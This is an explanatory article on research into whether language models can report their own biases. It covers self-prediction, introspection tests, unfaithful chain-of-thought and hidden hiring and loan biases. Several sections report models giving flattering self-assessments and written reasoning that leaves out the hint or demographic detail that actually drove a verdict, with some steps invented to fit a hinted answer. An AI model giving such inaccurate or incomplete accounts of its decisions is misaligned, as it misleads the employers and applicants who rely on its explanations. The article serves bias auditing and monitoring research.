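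Blandfort and Pawar gave the models different amounts of information, from a bare description of the situation to the exact items used in the test. They also asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and checked how well other models' answers and behaviour predicted each model's behaviour. If a model has special knowledge of itself, its answers about itself should predict its behaviour better than these substitutes do. The table gives the correlations on data that Blandfort and Pawar held back until they had fixed their methods and main claims. The averages cover all nine tests, or eight in the two rows that use measured rates.

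| Source of the prediction | Average across tests | Discrimination test |
|---|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description | +0.04 | −0.11 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from a description | +0.16 | +0.15 |
| The model on itself, shown its measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | −0.16 |
| A separate model shown the same rates | +0.28 | −0.04 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact items | +0.24 | +0.26 |
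| The model on AI agents in general, shown the exact items | +0.28 | +0.26 |
| Other models on themselves, shown the exact items | +0.35 | +0.29 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 | +0.31 |

When models predicted their own behaviour without seeing the exact test items, their predictions were almost unrelated to what they did. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, predicted that it would give way to an objecting user 0% of the time in every subject, and it predicted 0% for a capable AI assistant too. Seeing the items made the models' predictions about themselves more accurate, but no more accurate than their answers to the same question about AI agents in general. With the items shown, each model's predictions about itself correlated +0.27 with its own behaviour and +0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

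The models may have had the information but withheld anything embarrassing. To check, Blandfort and Pawar used a survey technique in which respondents say only how many statements on a list are true. The researcher compares totals from lists with and without the sensitive statement, so nobody has to admit to it directly. The technique produced a correlation of 0.00 for the six smaller models, on four tests that did not include demographic bias. This makes concealment a less likely explanation, although Blandfort and Pawar concede that they can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

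On the six tests where a high rate means harm, models predicted rates 15 percentage points lower when the question named them than when it asked about AI agents in general. The gap was 9 points when models could see the exact test items. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. The more flattering prediction was sometimes more accurate. On the flawed scoring rule test, models' predictions were only 2 points too low on average for themselves but 31 points too high for AI agents in general.

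Larger models were not clearly better at reporting their own biases. On the four tests suited to the comparison, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour was only 0.02 higher for the most capable models than for the smaller ones. The 95% confidence interval, from −0.12 to +0.17, is too wide to rule out a modest improvement. Across all twelve entries, models that knew more facts tended to give better self-reports (r = 0.48), but that is too few entries to establish a trend.

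### The result for discrimination

The discrimination test measures almost exactly what an employer would want to know. It covers 70 kinds of yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, a job or parole, grouped into nine topics. For each topic and demographic group, Blandfort and Pawar compared how often the model decided in the person's favour with how often it did so for a 40-year-old White man. The model had to predict the direction and size of the difference between the two rates.

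Predictions made from a description alone correlated −0.11 with the measured gaps. This average covers only seven of the twelve entries, because the other five models' gaps were too noisy to score. It is better read as a failure to predict than as a sign that models get their biases backwards. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that about three quarters of the reliable variation in the gaps was specific to individual models, so the models did have distinct biases to report. In a separate analysis of the smaller models, self-reports correlated +0.35 with behaviour but +0.74 with one another. The models largely gave the same account of discrimination, which fitted some of them because it was roughly right about AI in general.

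The model's self-reports did not shift in a flattering direction in this test, probably because the question was about a gap between two groups, and neither direction makes the model look better. A blunter question, such as "Do you discriminate?", has an obvious approved answer, so this result is no reason to trust a model that denies discriminating.

One result is evidence against the claim that models have no access to their own biases. When models saw the exact items, their predictions retained some accuracy after Blandfort and Pawar statistically controlled for other models' behaviour. The remaining correlation was +0.15 on the discrimination test (interval +0.05 to +0.26). Self-knowledge could explain this, but so could careful reading of the items, if it picked up something that the other models' average behaviour missed.

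The control questions are ambiguous in the opposite direction, because a model that reads a loan application to predict what AI agents in general would decide may partly work out its own decision. Blandfort and Pawar found signs of this in the test of factual knowledge. When one model predicted how another, named model would do, its predictions correlated +0.28 with its own performance and +0.21 with the named model's. Equal scores for "you" and "AI agents in general" therefore don't prove that the model lacks access to itself, only that asking about the model predicts its decisions no better than asking about AI agents in general. An employer who has the exact items to show the model can run the model on them and measure the gap.

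### Rejecting stereotypes and using them

A related self-audit is to ask a model whether it endorses a prejudice. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first reports that GPT-4 did very well on such tests. When a question gave too little information to choose between two people, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time. It also rejected statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

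Bai and colleagues then used indirect tests adapted from psychology. In one, the model reads a shuffled list of words and writes one of two group labels beside each. Given eight pleasant and eight unpleasant words, GPT-4 wrote "white" beside every pleasant word and "black" beside every unpleasant one. The score is the share of "black" labels that went to unpleasant words plus the share of "white" labels that went to pleasant words, minus 1. GPT-4's list scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the maximum, while an even split would score 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. Bai and colleagues tested eight models for 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, and found 19 of them.

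In a second test, the model writes short profiles of two people and assigns each a role. GPT-4 tended to recommend the Black candidate for a secretary job and the White candidate for an executive job. Given a married couple named Julia and Ben, it tended to have Julia lead a workshop on weddings and Ben lead one on management. When GPT-4's association score was one point higher, the odds of a stereotyped decision were about 2.7 times as high.

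The bias shrank when GPT-4 judged one person at a time. It recommended science for a woman in 91% of its answers and the humanities in 100%. This fits the audits of single applications, in which most of the newer models favoured women and Black applicants. To report its bias accurately, a model would have to specify the task, as with hiring decisions and salary offers.

Bai and colleagues also had GPT-4 review its own answers for bias, and it largely failed to find any. This may be partly because each answer contained little bias to find. Choosing Ben once to lead the management workshop is not a bias, since somebody has to lead it. The pattern exists only across many couples, and a model reviewing a single answer does not see the others.

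These results concern models from 2023 and 2024. They may overstate the link between associations and ordinary decisions, because the assignment tasks closely mirror the word tests. They are also indirect evidence about self-report, since disagreeing with a stereotype differs from predicting one's own behaviour. Still, they show that a model's stated opinions about groups are a poor predictor of how it will treat those groups.

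### Models that predict themselves

The best-known evidence for self-knowledge comes from *Looking Inward*, by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned models, or trained finished models further on specific examples, to predict some property of their own answer to a prompt, such as its second letter or whether it would be an even number. They then trained a different model to predict the first model's answers, using the same examples of its behavior. On new kinds of prompt, Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. Giving GPT-4o more examples raised its accuracy to only about 35%.

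Binder and colleagues also taught GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without telling it how its own answers would change. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. This meets the requirement that a report change when the behaviour does. Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates its answer internally and then reads off the property it was asked to predict.

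The ability was narrow. Before the special training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even afterwards, they failed to predict properties of longer texts, such as the tone of a film review they would write. None of the tasks involved judging people, but one resembled a test for bias because it concerned the effect of an irrelevant detail. In that task, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether a hint, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", would change their answer. Llama had no advantage in predicting itself here. It was right 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

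Models without such training have done poorly at reporting on themselves, even in grammar, which they handle well. Researchers compared models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to those sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The overview describes the evidence for models' privileged access to their own workings as mixed.

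### Describing a trained-in tendency

In experiments by Jan Betley and colleagues, models reported tendencies that nobody had described to them. One model, fine-tuned on examples of risky choices, reported that it preferred risk. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues reproduced this with smaller models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025). Their risk-seeking model correctly described its tendency in all of its responses, and a model trained to write insecure code did so in 85%.

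Bozoukov and colleagues then found that adding one fixed set of numbers to a model's activations produced nearly the whole effect. This small change altered both the model's behaviour and its description of that behaviour, which would explain how a model can report a tendency without reviewing its own decisions. But the changes for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, and adding either one did little to make a model report the other tendency. The result is an exception to the argument against self-audit, though it covers broad tendencies that researchers had deliberately trained in. A hiring bias may be small, may reverse between occupations, and is usually an unintended result of training.

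Plunkett and colleagues came closer to measuring a bias, because they asked how much weight each attribute carries. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each facing one type of choice. Macbeth, for example, was choosing between flats that differed in five attributes, including floor area and ceiling height. They drew the weight of each attribute at random, then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character without stating the weights.

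When Plunkett and colleagues asked the models for their weights in a fresh prompt, the answers correlated 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights inferred from their choices. The original models, without the learned preferences, scored 0.10 and −0.01, so common-sense guesses can't explain the result. After the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

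The training also improved reports about choices that the researchers had not shaped. For new characters, the correlations rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is the most encouraging result for self-audit, but it is harder to interpret because a model could use the same common knowledge to guess both what a character would choose and which attributes that character would care about. The comparison did not include another model as an outsider.

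Plunkett and colleagues have shown that training can make models better at reporting how much weight they give to different attributes when making choices. The choices in these experiments concerned flats, holidays and similar goods, and the attributes were ones a chooser is supposed to consider. An applicant's race is different, because post-training discourages a model from saying that race counts. The experiments did not test whether training can make a model report a weight it is not supposed to have.

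### Detecting a planted thought

In his own experiments, Lindsey recorded the activations associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added them to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, sometimes before they had written anything that could have revealed the concept to them. Lindsey stresses that "failures of introspection remain the norm".

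Later work has narrowed what this success means. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials that used only the prompt to push the model towards a concept, without tampering with its activations. Four openly available models often reported tampering in these trials too, which suggests that they were detecting something unusual rather than tampering specifically. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models can detect a disturbance without reliably identifying its content.

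In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues examined how hard such a task is. They disturbed a model's activations while it read one of nine sentences, then asked the model which sentence it was. The finished base model, which had no post-training, was right 89.6% of the time at the most favourable setting. But a very simple classifier reading the same activations was right 99.1% of the time, and it did better than chance even on an untrained network with random weights. The information was easy to extract from the activations, so finding it did not require a general ability to introspect.

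A planted disturbance is an unusual event during a single calculation. A model that could detect every such disturbance might still detect nothing unusual when a surname lowers an applicant's score, because a hiring bias is part of how the model normally works.

Other researchers train models to explain their own internal workings. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether a model can learn to explain its own workings better than another model trained to explain them. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), a model needs less training data to explain itself than to explain another model. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trains models to report simple internal signals, but does not establish whether they have privileged access without such training. This work could eventually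 produce models that report which details influenced a decision, but so far it concerns signals and mechanisms that researchers can already measure, not biases in judging people.

### Training a model on its own record

If training can improve self-reports, a developer could audit a model and then train it to report the results. But the same internal numbers produce both the model's decisions and its descriptions of them. Suppose a model approves women 3 percentage points more often than otherwise identical men, and the developer trains it to say so. The training changes the model's internal numbers, which might shrink the gap to 1 point while the model still reports 3. Training it to report the new gap could change the gap again, so repeating the process produces a stable, accurate report only if each round changes the model's decisions very little.

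Blandfort and Pawar observed this drift. They fine-tuned each of four models on records of its own "yes" or "no" answers to questions about its behaviour. Each model had to predict how much more often it affirmed a behaviour when "yes" meant affirming it than when "no" did. All four became better at predicting this gap, but the training also shifted the gap, by an average of about 0.27 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.05 for Gemma 4 31B.

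The new skill transferred poorly. On the discrimination test, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour rose by 0.41 for Gemma, 0.22 for Llama, 0.11 for Qwen 2.5 72B and 0.04 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. But the training also made Gemma, Llama and Qwen behave more typically, so they were easier for anyone to predict, while DeepSeek behaved less typically. Blandfort and Pawar therefore subtracted the change in how well other models' behaviour predicted each model's behaviour. The adjusted gains were 0.29 for Gemma, 0.14 for DeepSeek, 0.09 for Llama and 0.07 for Qwen. Elsewhere in the paper, a noise filter excludes the discrimination results for Llama and Qwen, so their gains are the least reliable.

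They also repeated the kind of training Binder and colleagues used, in which a model learns to predict single answers. Llama's accuracy on that task rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation between its self-reports and its behaviour rose only from +0.18 to +0.19, so the training did not teach it how it tends to behave across many answers.

A developer who trains a model to describe its biases must therefore measure them twice, once to obtain the training examples and again to find out whether the trained model still has the biases it describes. The self-reports may still be useful. Plunkett and colleagues suggest that researchers treat them as hypotheses to investigate, and an employer can do the same. If a self-report includes a penalty for gaps in employment, the employer has a reason to test pairs of CVs with and without a gap. The employer should also test any claim that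 the model ignores surnames.

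## Whether a model's stated reasoning shows its biases

Many screening tools have the model write out its reasons before each verdict, so an employer could look for bias in those reasons instead of asking the model whether it is biased. A self-report describes a tendency across many cases, such as favouring women, whereas the written reasons concern one applicant. They reveal a bias only if the model mentions the detail that caused it, such as the applicant's sex, when that detail changes the decision.

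A model's stated reasoning may not show its biases, as Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Turpin's team reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models gave detailed explanations for their wrong answers but never mentioned the pattern.

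Later experiments put a hint such as "the answer is C" in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Researchers also traced a model's internal calculations on a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". The model had worked backwards from 4, inventing an intermediate value that would lead to it.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts without planted hints, though at fairly low rates. For example, a model may answer "yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds cases in which the reasoning omits important parts of the decision without giving a false cause.

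### How the same facts support opposite verdicts

In an example from Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed a loan application from a 55-year-old janitor with a stated income of $156,564 who wanted to borrow $115,486 for a motorcycle. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model called the income "exceptionally high for a janitor", raised the possibility of fraud and rejected the application. When it described him as African American, the model called the same figure "a strong income level" and approved the loan.

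Either remark about the income is defensible, because the figure is odd for a janitor but would make repayment easier if true. A loan officer who read only one of the two responses would have little reason to suspect that ethnicity had affected it.

A biasing detail can affect the verdict in two ways. It can determine the verdict before the model writes reasons to fit it. Or it can change how the model weighs the income, so that the written reasoning does lead to the verdict but omits the detail's influence. Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful only if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. By that standard, the reasoning is incomplete in both cases.

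*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. That may be true when the reasoning really produces the answer, but an employer looking for bias still needs to know about the omitted detail. Many researchers assume that stated reasoning is complete enough to rely on. Barez and colleagues estimate that 21.7% of 1,000 papers using chain-of-thought reasoning relied on it as an account of the model's internal computation.

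### A search for unverbalized biases

*Biases in the Blind Spot*, by Arcuschin and colleagues, counts a bias as unverbalized if it meets two conditions. First, adding or removing a detail must flip significantly more decisions in one direction than in the other. Second, the model may cite the detail as a justification in at most 30% of the flipped pairs. Merely repeating the detail does not count as citing it.

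The search for such biases is automatic and needs only the model's inputs and outputs:

1. Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar cases and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 and proposes details that might sway a biased judge, without seeing any of the tested model's decisions.
2. A second model writes paired inputs for each proposed detail. A third checks whether the pairs differ in anything else that matters, and the software discards details that the pairs fail to isolate.
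3. The tested model judges the original applications. The software discards any detail that the model cites in more than 30% of its responses, since such a detail is not hidden.
4. The tested model judges 200 pairs for each remaining detail. The software counts the flips, applies McNemar's test and discards details that the model cites in more than 30% of the flipped pairs.
5. The software repeats the test on larger samples until the evidence is strong enough, success becomes very unlikely or the applications run out.

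The quality check in the second step removed 235 of 556 proposed details, including résumé length. The shorter résumés had also lost real accomplishments, so a model that preferred the longer ones might have been responding to those accomplishments rather than to length.

A small invented example shows how McNemar's test arrives at its probability. Suppose a tester varies the religion in 200 loan applications, and 12 pairs flip, 10 in favour of the minority religion and 2 against. The net gap is 8 in 200, or 4 percentage points. The test ignores the 188 pairs with matching verdicts and treats the 12 flips as coin tosses. Of the 4,096 possible sequences of 12 tosses, 66 contain exactly ten heads, 12 contain eleven and 1 contains twelve. The probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction is therefore:

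2 × (66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 ≈ 0.039

This result would pass the usual 5% threshold if religion were the only detail under test. But a tester who tries 50 details at that threshold should expect two or three false alarms, so Arcuschin and colleagues divide 5% by the number of details. For 50 details the threshold is 0.001, which the result does not meet. If 600 pairs produced 30 flips in favour and 6 against, the gap would still be 4 points, but the probability would be about 0.00007, low enough to pass. Religion would then count as an unverbalized bias if the model cited it in no more than 10 of the 36 flipped pairs.

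### What the search found

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on 1,336 résumés, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. In hiring, biases that the models did not mention in their stated reasoning changed interview rates by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Five models favoured women, and five favoured applicants with names or other details associated with Black people. Across all three tasks, every detected gender bias favoured women, and every detected racial or ethnic bias favoured minorities.

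The search also found biases that an audit of race and gender would miss. The table gives one example of each main kind.

| Detail favoured | Model and task | Gap (points) | Flipped decisions citing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female applicant | Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| Minority ethnicity | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4, loans | 3.7 | 12.4% |
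| Fluent Spanish | QwQ-32B, hiring | 4.0 | 11.8% |
| Formal writing | Gemma 3 27B, loans | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Flawless English | Gemma 3 12B, loans | 3.5 | 1.0% |

The preference for Spanish may be partly about ethnicity. In a follow-up on four other models, adding Spanish raised interview rates by 3.5 to 5 points, while adding French or German had little effect. Each comparison used only 200 pairs, and none of the results were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

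Models cited most of the details that affected their decisions. Moving a job applicant's address from a distant country to the employer's city raised the interview rate by 20 points, and the model always gave location as a reason. In one hiring test, good English raised interview rates by 21.5 points, and the model cited it in 79% of responses. Models rarely cited good English in loan decisions, so whether a model cites a detail can depend on the task.

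Special training in reasoning did not make these omissions rarer. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which had such training, with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant built from the same base model. On loans, the search found 99 significant effects for QwQ-32B and discarded 96 because the model cited them. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, it discarded 104 of 107 for the same reason. This left three unverbalized biases in each model. In an earlier study by James Chua and Owain Evans, however, reasoning models mentioned planted cues 59% of the time, compared with 7% for ordinary models.

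### Flips that happen by chance

A model can omit a detail from its reasoning because the detail had no effect. Arcuschin and colleagues ran each version of an application once and let the model pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so some pairs would have received different decisions even if the two versions had been identical. Complete reasoning would not cite religion when chance caused the difference.

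The 12.4% rate in the religion result is weaker evidence of concealment than it first appears. The gap of 3.7 points over 2,500 pairs, together with the reported p-value, implies roughly 350 flipped pairs, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against. If chance produced the 130, it probably produced about 130 in the other direction too. Religion would then have caused the remaining 90 or so, about a quarter of the total. The model could have cited religion in every one of those and still stayed below the 30% threshold.

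The ethnicity result is stronger. The same calculation gives about 150 flipped pairs, 120 in favour of minority applicants and 30 against. Ethnicity therefore probably caused around 60% of the flips, but the model cited it in 1.7%.

Chance also matters with newer models. *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol on CVs with different demographic cues and found no significant effect on either model's scores or rankings. Changing the cues altered the shortlists about as much as rerunning the same CVs did for GPT-6 Luna, and less for GPT-6.1 Sol. Random variation that large can hide a small bias. An auditor who finds a single pair of CVs where the decision changed with the cue, and reads the model's reasoning to find out why, may also be looking for a cause that does not exist.

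### Mentioning race and being influenced by it

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models. In admissions, it cited race in 67.5% of its responses to unaltered applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. It wrote of one applicant, "Shanice (likely underrepresented minority based on name)", and sometimes counted diversity as an advantage. In loan decisions, it sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it "irrelevant to financial underwriting".

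The search found 30 unverbalized biases among the other six models, counting each detail once per task. Grok shared only three of them. Of the remaining 27, the search discarded 10 because Grok cited the detail and 17 because the effect was not significant. Grok had no unverbalized biases in admissions, but this is no evidence that it treated applicants equally, because a model can cite race in its reasoning and still be biased by it.

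Mentioning race in its reasoning does not prove that race changed a model's decision. Grok might mention an applicant's background and reach the decision it would have reached anyway, or call the background irrelevant and still be influenced by it. Only paired inputs can distinguish these cases. Arcuschin and colleagues write that the racial bias in admissions "operates identically" in Grok and GPT-4.1. This is plausible but untested, because their search discarded race for Grok before running the pairs.

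The search can also count a denial as a disclosure. Under the paper's definition, a model that writes that race is "not a factor" has cited race. The search could therefore find no unverbalized biases in a biased model that regularly made such statements.

### What the search can miss

To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in Gemma 3 27B by adding instructions to its prompt. In 40 tests they told it to favour some applicants secretly, and in another 40 to do so openly. The search found 34 of the 40 secret biases and got the direction right each time. It correctly discarded all 40 open ones. It missed the other six secret biases because the model that checks for citations mistook ordinary financial reasoning for a mention of the hidden detail.

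These planted biases were probably easier to detect than natural ones, because the model was instructed always to approve one kind of applicant and always to reject the other, whereas the natural biases changed approval rates by a few percentage points. When Arcuschin and colleagues repeated the loan search five times on Gemma 3 12B, they found a gender bias every time but a bias towards minority ethnicity only twice. A single search that finds no bias is therefore weak evidence that a model has none.

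The search also tests only the details that a language model proposes after reading 30 applications. If employment gaps are not among them, the search will not test them, however strongly they affect decisions. Testers can add their own suggestions, but the list may still be incomplete.

### Sixty-three flipped résumés

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models screen real résumés under different names, with details about actual employers added. In one of these settings, Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rate was 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates than for white and male ones. They examined its reasoning on the 63 résumés where changing the candidate's race or gender changed the decision, and none of it acknowledged either one.

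They also checked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o in settings where those models were biased. Neither a keyword search nor a review by GPT-4o found any reasoning that mentioned race or gender.

If the 63 résumés are a fair sample, the true rate of mentions could be as high as about 5%, even though none were found. Some of the flips may have been random, but a net gap of 10 points is too large for chance to explain them all. An employer who looked for the bias in the model's stated reasoning would have missed it.

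### Biased reasoning and biased answers

Reasoning can also express a prejudice openly. Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, tested how well biased reasoning predicts biased answers. They gave five small models questions about social groups. Some questions lacked the information needed to answer them. For example, a question might ask which of two people committed a crime when nothing in the text pointed to either. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, judged whether the reasoning was biased.

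Bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers were positively correlated for most of the 11 kinds of bias, but the correlation was always below 0.6. Biased reasoning is therefore a warning sign, but a model can also give a biased answer without biased reasoning. The figures are rough because Rajwal and colleagues counted every wrong answer as biased, including ordinary mistakes. They also found that putting a model's own unbiased reasoning into the prompt generally made its answers less biased, so the reasoning affected the answers.

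Writing out reasoning can create flips as well as remove them. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) had three open reasoning models predict, with and without reasoning, whether a person earned more than $50,000, would commit another crime or would default on a credit card. Among 41,404 pairs of cases that differed only in the person's sex or race, reasoning removed 620 flips and created 3,508, raising the share of pairs with different predictions from 1.7% to 8.6%.

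Pan and colleagues also cut the reasoning off at successive points and made the model answer immediately. In the pairs where reasoning created a flip, the difference in the probability of "yes" between the two versions grew as the reasoning continued. It averaged 0.02 without reasoning and 0.84 by the end.

Not all of these flips are evidence of prejudice. They divided fairly evenly overall, with 1,638 in one direction and 1,870 in the other. The models always picked the most likely token, so random sampling did not cause the flips, but changing "he" to "she" can alter a long piece of reasoning just as any small edit might. A comparison with pairs that differed in some neutral word would have shown how often this happens. The flips did lean clearly in one direction when QwQ-32B predicted reoffending. Reasoning created 269 flips in which the model predicted that only the non-White version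 of the defendant would reoffend, and 82 in which it predicted that only the White version would.

### Hard problems and easy excuses

METR, which evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that stated reasoning is useful. It suggests treating the reasoning as a scratchpad for tasks that require memory or planning, not as a full account of what influenced the answer. A model that can't solve a problem in a single step has to write down intermediate results, which a monitor can read. METR's experiments suggest that such reasoning may give developers enough information to monitor models in practice.

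Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found that models depend more on their written reasoning when a task is hard for them. They took correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model then reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems. On the easy problems, it usually reached the right answer despite the error. The pattern also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B, though both models are small.

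In Anthropic's experiments with hints, reasoning was on average less faithful on harder questions. Reasoning that left out the hint was also longer than reasoning that mentioned it. One possible explanation is that a hint lets the model avoid the difficult work. A hard question therefore does not guarantee that the reasoning will reveal every influence. A monitor can expect to see an influence only if the model has to write something down for that influence to affect the answer.

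Karvonen and Marks suggest that résumé screening differs from hard problems in this respect, because a model can easily produce plausible reasons for either verdict. Suppose an applicant has an excellent sales record but has changed jobs three times in four years. The model can cite "proven results" to justify an interview or "limited commitment" to justify a rejection. Unless the employer has specified how much each fact should count, a reader cannot identify either reason as a mistake. The applicant's name can change how the model weighs these facts without appearing in its stated reasoning.

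Some parts of screening do require written work. A model may need to add up an applicant's relevant experience across nine overlapping jobs, and an employer can check that calculation. But the model must still decide whether six years of experience outweighs a missing qualification, and a bias can enter there. Comparing the reasoning for paired inputs can expose the bias, as with the janitor's income, but the employer must first create the second version of the input and run the model on it.

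## What the word "unbiased" means to a model trained on text

Employers who cannot find a model's biases by reading its reasoning may try to prevent them by adding "be unbiased" to the prompt. A model can define the word, but the instruction's effect on its verdicts depends on how pretraining documents used the word and which answers people approved of in post-training. The instruction should help if training linked "unbiased" to fair decisions, but if training linked it mainly to careful wording, the model may word its answers more carefully without changing its decisions.

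### A mixture of kinds of text

What tends to come next in a document depends on what kind of document it is. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, illustrate this with a training collection drawn from just two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. To predict the next token, a model must estimate from the context which source it is reading, so its prediction is a weighted sum:

P(next token | context) = Σ P(source | context) × P(next token | context, source)

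The vertical bar means "given", and the sum runs over the sources. Suppose the context makes Wikipedia 80% likely and Reddit 20% likely, and a certain slang word comes next 1% of the time on Wikipedia and 20% on Reddit. The model gives the word a probability of 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.048. If a few chatty sentences then make Reddit 70% likely, the probability rises to 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.143.

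The formula is a rule of probability, so it holds however we divide text into kinds. One kind could be text that somebody has called unbiased. Putting "unbiased" in a prompt gives more weight to such text and to text that resembles it. On its own, the word might suggest a statistics textbook or a product review promising an honest opinion. In a prompt with a job description and a CV, it is more likely to suggest writing about fair hiring.

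People who write about fair hiring disagree about what it requires. Some recommend applying the same criteria to everyone and ignoring sex. Others argue that evaluators undervalue women and should deliberately compensate. Both groups may call their approach unbiased. The word is also ambiguous in another way, because it can mean either accuracy or equal treatment.

In the invented example below, the gap is the probability of "yes" for a woman minus the probability for an identical man.

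| Kind of text | Gap (points) | Weight without "unbiased" | Weight with "unbiased" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hiring decisions | −4 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Equal treatment | 0 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Deliberate compensation | +10 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The model's overall gap is the weighted sum of the three:

- without the word: 0.90 × (−4) + 0.05 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = −3.1 points
- with the word: 0.20 × (−4) + 0.50 × 0 + 0.30 × 10 = +2.2 points

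The word has replaced a bias against women with a smaller bias against men, even though equal treatment now has the largest weight. The gap would be zero if compensation had a weight of 0.08 and equal treatment had 0.72, but only because two opposite biases would cancel. Anything else in the prompt that shifted the weights, such as a paragraph about the company's values, could bring a gap back.

Real models are more complicated. The applicant's name is part of the context, so it can change how much weight the model gives each kind of text, as well as the verdict within each kind. Post-training also changes the model, so a finished assistant doesn't simply continue a prompt as its pretraining sources would.

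### Training with labels

Developers can also add labels to training text on purpose. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) did this with small models of 124 million parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They used a separate program, called a classifier, to score every sentence of the training text for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language, and then put a tag meaning "good" or "bad" in front of each sentence based on its score.

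After training, Korbak and colleagues gave the model the "good" tag and had it write 4,096 short texts. Their average toxicity score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for texts from a model trained without tags. The tagged model had learned from the toxic sentences without imitating them. Removing the worst documents from the training text also reduced bad output, but made the models less capable in two of the three tasks they tried.

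Adding the feedback late worked less well. In a task about leaking personal information, where lower scores are better, the average score was 0.0013 with feedback throughout training, 0.0018 when it began halfway through, and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. Most developers rely on post-training, which comes even later.

In the toxicity experiment, "good" meant only that one classifier had given a sentence a low toxicity score. That classifier was a version named "unbiased", but such a name doesn't guarantee a lack of bias. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), 18 of 19 language models rated texts in African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules, as more toxic than texts in standard American English. A developer who let one of those 18 models assign the tags would teach the next model that using standard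 American English is part of writing well.

A label can also affect how much a model learns from the text that carries it. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people random aliases. They fine-tuned a model on questions and answers about the aliases, along with statements that claimed to identify the person behind each one. One random string of characters marked the true statements and another marked the false ones. They then trained the model on statements about new aliases, each marked with one of the two strings, but without any questions. When tested, the model made more use of the statements marked with the string that had marked true ones in the first round.

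The difference was small but statistically significant, and all the experiments used simple artificial data. When the researchers asked the model directly whom an alias stood for, it did better on statements with a brand-new tag than on those with the trusted one, and this result remains unexplained.

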